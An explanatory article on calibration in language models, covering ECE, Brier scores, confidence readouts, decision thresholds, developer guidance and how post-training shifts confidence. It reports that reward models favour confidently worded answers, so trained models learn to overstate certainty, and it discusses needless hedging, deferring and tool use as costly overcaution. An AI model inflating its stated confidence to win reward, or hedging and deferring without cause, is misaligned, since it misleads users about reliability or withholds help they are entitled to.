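# Calibration as a training target for machine learning systems, and why trained models can end up underconfident

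## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Meteorologists developed the idea for rain forecasts, and machine learning researchers adopted it for programs that attach a probability to each answer. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat, 0.8", and a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) might answer a question and add that it is 80% sure. If about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right, the model is calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

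Most concern about the calibration of language models has been about overconfidence, because people act on confident wrong answers. Underconfidence is easier to miss, partly because the calibration measure researchers quote most often can give the same value for an overconfident model and an underconfident one.

### The definition

Later writers borrow their wording from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. This definition doesn't require a "true" chance of rain on any single day, which Dawid doubted anyone could determine. That makes it fairly well suited to language models, which can be asked questions with fixed answers, such as the capital of Australia. Nobody can check "80% sure it is Canberra" on its own,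 but people can check whether 80% of all the answers a model gave at 80% confidence were correct.

Dawid also proved that forecasters must be certain they will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far, if their probabilities obey the laws of probability and they learn each day how yesterday's forecast came out. Their own confidence is therefore weak evidence that they are calibrated, and someone else has to check their forecasts against the outcomes.

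For a model, let c stand for its confidence, meaning the probability it gives, in whatever form, that its answer is right. Calibration is then the condition

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, the share that are right is c. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define calibration this way in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and add that no finite test can verify it exactly. Confidence is continuous, and a value like 0.8137 may turn up only once. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right.

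### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the confidence gap

A reliability diagram plots those bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, since the answers there are right more often than the confidence implies, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare two image classifiers on the same set of photographs. The average confidence of a small five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy. They also note that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a handful of cases.

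Hence the appetite for a single number. The usual one is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each bin, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy, drop the sign, and average these distances with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

The confidence gap, a simpler measure, is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole set, so it is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) borrowed this measure from psychology because, they say, ECE does not show the direction of the error.

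Two invented models show how much hangs on this. Each answers 100 questions, half with confidence 0.9 and half with confidence 0.6.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50 | 49 | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| A | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.6 | 50 | 37 | 0.74 | −0.14 |

Model A's ECE is half of 0.08 plus half of 0.20, which is 0.14. Model B's is half of 0.14 plus half of 0.14, which is also 0.14, so the two models are equally miscalibrated on the standard measure. But Model A is underconfident at both levels, and its average confidence of 0.75 and accuracy of 0.89 give a confidence gap of −0.14. Model B's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so its gap is zero, even though it is overconfident by 0.14 on one half of its answers and underconfident by 0.14 on the other.

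An ECE alone is therefore never evidence of underconfidence, and a gap near zero doesn't show that a model is calibrated. The two numbers are much more useful together, because the size of the gap can never exceed the ECE and equals it only when no two bins err in opposite directions, as with Model A. If the ECE is well above the size of the gap, overconfidence in some bins is cancelling underconfidence in others, and only the results for each bin will show where. Errors can also cancel within a bin, so putting all of Model B's answers into one wide bin reduces its ECE to zero.

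Small samples have the opposite effect and raise ECE. If each of 50 answers has a 0.6 probability of being right, the number of right answers will seldom be exactly 30. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so these chance deviations don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model with the same 50–50 split of confidences would typically have an ECE between 0.04 and 0.05 on 100 questions, so a reported ECE of a few hundredths on a small test is little evidence of miscalibration.

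### Scores that reward the true probability

An older way to grade probabilities is to score each one against what happened. Brier (1950) proposed such a score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written for the U.S. Weather Bureau when, by his account, meteorologists had been arguing over how to verify forecasts for more than half a century. The Brier score, as it is now called, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An answer given at 0.9 scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

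The attraction of the Brier score is that the best policy under it is to state the true probability. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero only when c = p. Setting c 0.1 below p adds as much to the average penalty as setting it 0.1 above p.

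Statisticians call a score proper if stating the true probability does at least as well in expectation as stating any other, and strictly proper if it always does better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat this property as essential and warn against scores that look sensible but lack it. One such score is the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.30. A forecaster trying to minimize this penalty would therefore claim certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

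Log loss is the other strictly proper score in common use. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Neural networks for classification commonly minimise it in training. Log loss penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with probability 0.9 has a log loss of 2.3, rising to 4.6 at 0.99 and infinity at 1.0, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Developers can also turn either score into a training reward.

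Neither score measures calibration alone. In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the answers by stated confidence. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Calibration error, which meteorologists call "reliability" even though zero is the best score, is the average squared distance between the confidence in each group and the accuracy in that group. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of answers that are right, and it is largest when b is one half. The identity is exact when all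 the answers in each group have the same confidence. If a group is a bin containing a range of confidence values, there is a small remainder.

For the two invented models the parts come out like this:

| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0232 | 0.0081 | 0.0979 | 0.1130 |
| B | 0.0196 | 0.0001 | 0.1875 | 0.2070 |

Model B has almost no resolution. Its 0.9 answers are right 76% of the time and its 0.6 answers 74% of the time, so its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Model A's confidence does distinguish them, and its only flaw is that it is too low. In Siegert's derivation, the calibration term is the amount by which the score would improve if we replaced each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. Relabeling Model A's 0.9 as 0.98 and its 0.6 as 0.80 lowers its Brier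 score from 0.1130 to 0.0898 without changing any answers.

A forecaster who always states the base rate would give every one of Model A's answers a confidence of 0.89. Its calibration error and ECE would both be zero. Dawid made this point about a weatherman who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, and Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, also notes that such a forecast is always reliable but hardly informative. It doesn't help a user decide which of the hundred answers to double-check. It still has a better Brier score than Model A, 0.0979 against 0.1130, because Model A loses more by understating its confidence than it gains by separating the answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be. Model A has the better score once its confidence values are corrected.

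Bröcker proved that the same three-way split exists for every strictly proper score, including log loss. A better Brier score or log loss may therefore come from better calibration, from better sorting of right answers from wrong ones, or from a different base rate. In weather forecasting, the climate sets the base rate. When the event is "this answer is right", the base rate is the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model will usually have a better Brier score even if it is no better calibrated. Nearly all of the difference between Models A and B comes from the base-rate term. Researchers who want to isolate the sorting often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so a badly underconfident model can have a perfect AUROC.

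### Calibrated on which questions?

Gneiting and Raftery describe calibration as "a joint property of the forecasts and the events", so it depends on the questions as well as the model. The same model can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another.

Michael and colleagues ran eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Across all six sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time, a confidence gap of +9 points. The gap was also positive on logical puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but nearly all the models were underconfident on a set of science trivia called SciQ. Whether a model is underconfident therefore depends on the questions, and the pooled gap depends on the mix of question sets. Confidence that a model learned on one set of questions may likewise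 be too high or too low on another.

Gneiting and Raftery caution that two forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only when both forecast the same cases. Otherwise, one of them may have had easier cases.

### Where a language model's confidence can be read

With a weather forecaster there is only one number to look at. A language model offers several places to look.

The most direct measure of confidence uses the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, rescale them to add up to one, and take the largest as the confidence. For a free-text answer, they usually average the probabilities of the answer's tokens in some way. That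 average is harder to interpret, because it measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Michael and colleagues encountered a different problem. When a model reasons aloud before it answers and has already written that the answer must be C, the token C is almost certain to follow, however uncertain the earlier reasoning was.

Agreement between repeated samples gives an estimate of a model's confidence without access to its internals. If a model answers the same question ten times, with the randomness normally used in generating text, and seven answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. But a model can make the same mistake every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 100 trivia questions from two families of models with three further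 samples each. The samples unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are very small, but they show that unanimous agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase in a model's output expressing how sure it is. It is the form of confidence that most users could see, but it is coarse. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from models trained to reason at length before answering. Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues reworded prompts without changing their meaning, stated confidence in the same fixed answers moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. For a system that accepts answers with stated confidence above 0.8 and sends the rest to a human, this changed the decision in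 4% to 9% of cases.

Models also express confidence through hedges such as "probably" and "I believe", which researchers must convert to numbers to measure calibration. One way is to assign a number range to each phrase in advance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt that has the model choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0.0–0.1 to "Almost certain" for 0.9–1.0. Readers of ordinary prose have no such scale. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed hedged answers in seven languages to native speakers and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to convey. The average range was more than 0.2 wide in every language, and Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less confident than speakers of the other languages did.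 Whether a model's hedges show underconfidence therefore depends partly on how researchers convert them to numbers.

Abstention, or declining to answer, is the crudest way for a model to express uncertainty. "I don't know" suggests that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, but it gives neither the confidence nor the threshold, and it leaves no answer to mark right or wrong. Researchers have to decide how to handle such replies. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses, out of tens of thousands, in which models said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". That is a tiny fraction, but the same rule applied to a more cautious model could remove the cases that would show its underconfidence.

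These readings can disagree, even within one model. Terranova and colleagues compared all of them except abstention in 23 versions of openly available models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, hedging, and stated percentages. Some verbal confidences fell below 0.25 on questions with four options, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In a smaller check without answer options, hedging did better than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54, though both were very poorly calibrated. Michael and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two Llama models and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, even on multiple choice. Their models had reasoned aloud first, which may well explain the difference.

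*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives the cleanest evidence because it held the answers fixed. The study collected answers and stated confidence from five open models on four sets of questions, making 20 combinations, then measured the token probability of each same answer after different prompts. After the bare question, the average probability was 0.149, and it fell below accuracy, indicating underconfidence, in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability, the average was 0.732, and it exceeded accuracy, indicating overconfidence, in all 20. The models, answers and grading were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt.

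Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. A possible explanation is that a chat model given a bare question may be about to write a full sentence, so it assigns the short answer a low probability whether or not that answer is true. Such a low probability is weak evidence that the model doubts the answer. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt provides a neutral baseline, and that the choice of prompt should depend on how the probability will be used. If a system will use the probability to decide whether to give its own answer, the probability should be measured with the prompt that produced that answer.

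## Why is calibration worth having, and what does underconfidence cost?

Calibration matters because people and programs make decisions with a model's confidence. The simplest decision is whether to act on an answer or defer, which might mean leaving a question blank, asking someone else or waiting. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs w and deferring is worth 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth, on average,

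p − (1 − p)w = p(1 + w) − w.

Acting on an answer has positive expected value when p, the probability that it is right, exceeds w/(1 + w), where w is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If the harm is four times the benefit, w is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. The threshold is the same on an exam that gives one point for a right answer, deducts four for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a blank.

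Nobody knows p for a single question, so the decision has to rest on the model's confidence. Suppose w = 4. A model that is right 90% of the time on a type of question but gives 75% confidence defers, and forgoes an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 per question. A model that is right 70% of the time but gives 90% confidence acts, and loses an average of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 per question. The two losses are equal because 0.9 and 0.7 are equally far from the threshold of 0.8. In general, a decision on the wrong side of a threshold t loses an average of (1 + w) × |p − t|.

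Miscalibration does no harm unless it changes a decision. Model A, the invented underconfident model from the previous section, gave 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 98% were right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 80% were right. With w = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and Model A acts on all hundred answers, as it should. With w = 2 the threshold rises to 0.67, so it withholds the second fifty, which would have earned 20 points. With w = 19 the threshold is 0.95, so it withholds all hundred, including the first fifty, which would have earned 30 points.

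A user with one fixed w could still use Model A by lowering the threshold to suit it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't rely on that, because its users face different stakes. Dividing every payoff by 1 + w puts those stakes on one scale, where a wrong decision loses |p − t|, with p the true probability and t the user's threshold. If the model's confidence is c, the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (c − p)²/2. This is half of what the same miscalibration adds to the Brier score, so training on the Brier score amounts to training for users whose thresholds are spread evenly. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, being off by 0.30 loses 36 times as much as being off by 0.05, in either direction.

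Good decisions need resolution as well as calibration. With w = 4, a model that assigns 0.75 confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time defers on every question and scores zero.

### Reviewers, tools, agents and advice

Deferring is seldom worth exactly zero. When a system hands a case to a human, it gets the human's answer in place of the model's and pays for the human's time. If the human is right with probability q and a review costs k, the model should answer alone when

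p > q − k/(1 + w).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 (w = 4), and each review subtracts 0.5 points. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, review is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is below 85%. If a model is right 92% of the time but reports 80% confidence, every case goes to review, for an average loss of 0.35 points per case compared with accepting the model's answers. If reviewers' hours are limited, these cases also take time away from others where the model really is likely to be wrong.

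The formula also works for tool calls, with q as the accuracy after a web search or calculation and k as the time and money it takes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives examples of when a model should use a tool and when it can answer from memory. The model should look up the population of Paraguay, since a remembered figure is probably out of date. It can recall the MD5 hash of "hello" (a short fingerprint computed from the text), because that hash appears all over the web. For the hash of "gremlin", it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. An underconfident model would use a tool in all three cases.

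Small errors in confidence compound for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which independently succeeds 97% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 74% of the time. An agent that estimates 90% for each step will put the chance of finishing at 35%, and if it is set to stop when failure seems more likely than success, it will abandon a job it would usually complete. If each step instead succeeded 90% of the time and the agent estimated 97%, it would carry on with a job that fails about two times in three.

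Someone taking advice has a similar choice between the adviser's answer and their own. A person who is right 80% of the time would do better by following a model that is right 90% of the time, but if the model's stated confidence is only 75%, they have no reason to follow it.

### Is underconfidence the safer error?

Many people would still prefer a model that errs on the low side. A confident error misleads because it gives the reader no reason to check. It can also do irreversible harm. OpenAI's examples include a financial transaction and a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex. A needless question wastes only a few seconds. The arithmetic gives this view some support. With w = 4, deferring forgoes at most 1 per question, while acting can lose as much as 4, so deferring has the milder worst case when nobody knows how far to trust a model's confidence.

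The known harm of an error should be accounted for in the threshold, not in the model's confidence. The threshold of 0.8 already reflects the weight of 4 on errors. If a mistake would be irreversible, the user can set w at 99 and require 99% confidence. If waiting keeps open the chance to act later, deferring is worth more and the threshold rises further. Lowering the model's confidence as well counts the same harm twice. This could happen with the model in the first example, which is right 90% of the time but reports 75%, if someone lowered its confidence for safety and a user then applied a threshold of 0.8 that already allowed for the harm of errors.

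A probability biased for one use is also wrong for every other use. Lowering the confidence that a mole is benign from 0.95 to 0.85 makes a doctor more careful, but lowering the confidence that a mole is malignant by the same amount makes the doctor less careful. Whether lower confidence is more cautious depends on what the probability is used for, and a general-purpose model usually lacks that information.

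This reply is convincing when software compares a confidence score with a threshold. It is weaker when a person is reading prose, with no threshold in mind and no record of how often the model has been right. Expressed doubt may then be the only thing that makes them check. Experiments are needed to determine whether it leads them to check the answers that need checking.

### What hedging did to people's decisions

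Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A human "Helper" could see a target pattern of four blocks and described them to an AI "Worker", which had to find them among 24 similar-looking blocks. The Helper could not see what the Worker picked. The Worker, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, usually reported its moves confidently and often just repeated the Helper's own vague description.

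The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, who took the Helper's role. After each of the Worker's replies, participants rated how confident it sounded and how likely the move was to be right. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the Worker to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, which differed only in the message or the view of the board. In one version, they used the known answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added the same hedge wherever GPT-4.1's probabilities, which they had asked for separately, were widely spread over the pieces.

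| Version | People | Apparent confidence (0–100) | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 41 | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus precise description of the piece | 42 | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 42 | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 42 | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
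| Original message plus view of the board | 43 | 83.3 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The Worker was right on only about 36% of these moves, so the original messages sounded far too sure, and people accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate. A precise description helped significantly. Adding hedges to wrong moves reduced acceptance of them by another 20.7 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). On the 36 moves that actually carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 59% to 34% (p = 0.014). The small drop in acceptance of right moves was not significant.

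The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered its apparent confidence just as much but did not clearly improve decisions. Compared with the description alone, acceptance of wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of right moves overall fell by 18.4 points. Neither change was significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.09). The closest evidence of how underconfidence affects readers comes from the 13 right moves that carried a hedge, where acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though Poelitz and colleagues did not test that drop for significance.

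Of the 42 hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty, 29 (69%) were on wrong moves. Since about 64% of all the moves were wrong, random hedges would have done nearly as well. Across a larger set of 554 moves, GPT-4.1 gave the piece it placed a 55% chance on average and was right 53% of the time, a confidence gap close to zero. Its probabilities were therefore nearly unbiased overall, but its uncertainty did little to identify which moves were wrong.

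The threshold arithmetic, applied to the table's averages taken at face value, suggests that hedges from the model's own uncertainty leave people better off than the description alone only when accepting a wrong move does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. At that ratio, with a Worker this unreliable, people would have done better still by accepting nothing. This is a poor result for hedging as a general precaution, because the setting should have favored it. With a Worker that was usually right, more of the misplaced hedges would have fallen on right answers.

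The participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences, and a four-block puzzle is very different from medical advice. But Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, in which hedged responses made people less confident, less likely to accept answers, and no more accurate.

The same study also shows that models often express too little doubt. When the researchers replayed the game's instructions to three models, all three made many mistakes, but GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

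### What developers say they want

Developers' published aims warn against both overconfidence and underconfidence, though not always in the same place or in equal detail. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave. They want Claude to be helpful, but not in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". This clearly discourages needless doubt, but it concerns habitual hedging and doesn't specify how closely confidence should match accuracy. The document doesn't permit overclaiming either, because it treats honesty as part of ethical conduct, which it generally ranks above helpfulness.

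Askell and Carlsmith also give a reason to avoid blanket caution in training. They worry that teaching Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person, could generalize into a habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. They offer this as their present understanding and cite no experiment. A rule to hedge every medical answer seems to carry the same risk.

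In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Taken literally, that rules out feigned doubt as well as feigned certainty, but most readers would probably take it as a request to admit uncertainty.

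The October 2025 version was much more explicit. In it OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A model that follows this ranking has a reason to avoid underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because a hedged right answer ranks second. The order also matches the payoffs at the start of this section, with right answers above deferring and deferring above wrong answers. The ranking doesn't include the distances between the five outcomes, so it sets no threshold.

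In that version, OpenAI criticizes needless doubt in several examples. It rates a correct hash of "hello" as having "minor issues" if the model adds "If I remember correctly". Replying to a hard mathematics problem with "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, and so is asking which Rochester the user means when the model could guess and state its assumption. But it is also a violation to guess that a pill in a blurry photograph is ibuprofen. The rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would or should change what the user does, which is roughly what the threshold rule implies. Under that guidance, the model should give more explicit warnings when the stakes are high, but it need not report a lower probability than it assigns.

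This wording may no longer be in force. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, but the revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI has kept working against both faults, at least in its product updates. Its *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe a version of GPT-5.3 with fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

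One default in the 2025 version makes the threshold rule hard for ordinary users to apply. OpenAI wanted the model to express uncertainty in conversational language rather than percentages unless someone asks for numbers. A user who needs 80% confidence before acting then has to decide whether "I think" means at least 80%.

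## How are models trained to be calibrated?

A language model learns to predict text in pre-training. In post-training, developers use examples, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Pre-training tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities, but post-training usually makes models overconfident, and most calibration training is meant to correct this.

### What text prediction does for calibration

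Pre-training minimizes the log loss on each next token in a text. Because log loss is strictly proper, a model minimizes its average loss by giving each token its true probability. Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain passages, and the next token in 70% of them is "B". Giving "B" a probability of 0.7 results in an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9.

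If those passages are multiple-choice questions followed by their answers, the probabilities of the answer letters should roughly match how often each letter is right. But the model learns the frequencies in the text, so it gives a popular misconception a probability that reflects its popularity. The guarantee also applies to the model's expected loss on new text, not the loss on its training examples. A network that sees the same examples many times can lower its training loss by becoming overconfident about them, which may partly explain why the 110-layer image classifier described earlier was overconfident. Language models see most of their training text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to do this.

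*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the ECE of the models' token probabilities was between 0.04 and 0.10. When the same models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, their calibration was much worse, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52. Log loss trains a model to write "90%" where people would write it, which has little to do with how often the model itself is right.

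### How post-training makes models overconfident

Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report were among the early works to find that post-training harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this effect in six models. On average, post-training and the chat template (a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant) together raised accuracy from 68% to 73% and ECE from 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training accounted for 0.13 of the increase in ECE, and the chat template for the other 0.03.

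These ECE values cover all four options of each question, including those the model did not choose. Exactly one option is right and the four probabilities add up to about one, so average confidence and accuracy are both about 0.25, and the confidence gap is close to zero regardless of how well calibrated the model is. Overconfidence here means probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

The same researchers then placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 0.16 when measured by the probability of the word "true", by 0.18 for stated percentages and by 0.27 on a seven-step verbal scale. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, and the researchers recommend this as a fix that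 needs no retraining. But they asked about every answer option, and three out of four options are wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have lowered ECE. On a set of mostly right answers, the same change could leave a model underconfident.

The rewards cause part of the damage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to get high scores from it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2025) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not they are right, so a language model can raise its score just by expressing more confidence. The paper proposed two corrections, but neither helped much when *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) tested them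 on trivia questions. ECE was 0.33 with one and 0.36 with the other, compared with 0.35 for the original model.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually learn from a correctness-only reward. This reward ignores stated confidence and pushes token probabilities to extremes. Suppose a model gives probability π to an answer that has a 0.7 chance of being right, and 1 − π to another that has a 0.3 chance. Its expected reward is

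0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π,

which is highest at π = 1. Log loss on the same question is lowest at π = 0.7.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an example of this drift. Correctness-only training on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's confidence also varied less from answer to answer, which made it less useful for identifying doubtful answers.

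Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared correctness-only rewards with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from right answers by minimizing log loss. For each task, they trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples. These are the results for the largest, with confidence read from the probability of the answer token:

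| Qwen3-8B | Commonsense questions: accuracy | ECE | Content moderation: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| Correctness-only reward | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |

The correctness-only reward seems to have improved calibration a little, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model's higher accuracy. If a model's confidence is always close to 1, its confidence gap is close to its error rate, so making fewer errors shrinks the gap. On the commonsense questions, for example, the model was wrong 16.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.148.

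The comparison isn't quite fair, because the supervised models answered immediately while the others reasoned first, and reasoning alone pushes the answer token's probability towards 1. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the original models and concluded that the reward had no calibrated responses to reinforce. Their method adjusts the answer token's probability directly during reinforcement learning. It cut ECE by up to 0.09 at about the same accuracy and removed the most extreme overconfidence.

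### Rescaling confidence after training

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and corrects its confidence afterwards. Take a confidence p, convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), multiply by a constant a, and convert back. The corrected confidence is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

If a is below 1, confidence moves towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. For example, a = 0.5 turns 0.9 into 0.75. If a is above 1, confidence moves away from 0.5, which forecasters call extremising. With a = 2, 0.9 becomes 0.99 and 0.6 becomes 0.69. This method is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/a.

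Developers choose a single temperature by minimizing log loss on questions with known answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method as a baseline. Another of its baselines predicted a different temperature for each answer from features such as the answer's length and original confidence.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and then adds a second constant, b, so it can also shift every confidence up or down. For example, Model A, the invented underconfident model from the first section, was right 98% of the time at 0.9 confidence and 80% of the time at 0.6. Temperature scaling with a = 1.77 raises the 0.9 to the correct 0.98, but raises the 0.6 only to 0.67. Platt scaling with a = 1.40 and b = 0.82 corrects both.

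Neither method adds any information. As long as a is positive and the same for every answer, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC. Model B's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so its a would be about 0.06, giving every answer a calibrated but nearly useless confidence of about 0.75.

Platt scaling makes a model's average confidence equal its accuracy on the questions used to fit it. This is because the slope of the log loss with respect to the intercept b is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and that slope is zero at the minimum. The model can still be overconfident or underconfident on other questions. For example, constants fitted to hard questions, on which the model was overconfident, can leave it underconfident on easy ones.

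### Fine-tuning on measured success rates

Another approach is to show the model what its confidence should have been, which developers can estimate from its record on similar questions. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B:

1. They asked the model each question several times, typically ten, and kept the most common answer.
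2. They recorded its consistency, the share of samples that agreed with that answer.
3. They worked out how often answers with that consistency were right, and used this success rate as the target confidence. If answers with 90% agreement were right 70% of the time, the target was 0.7. They also added a little random noise, so that the model would not learn just a handful of values.
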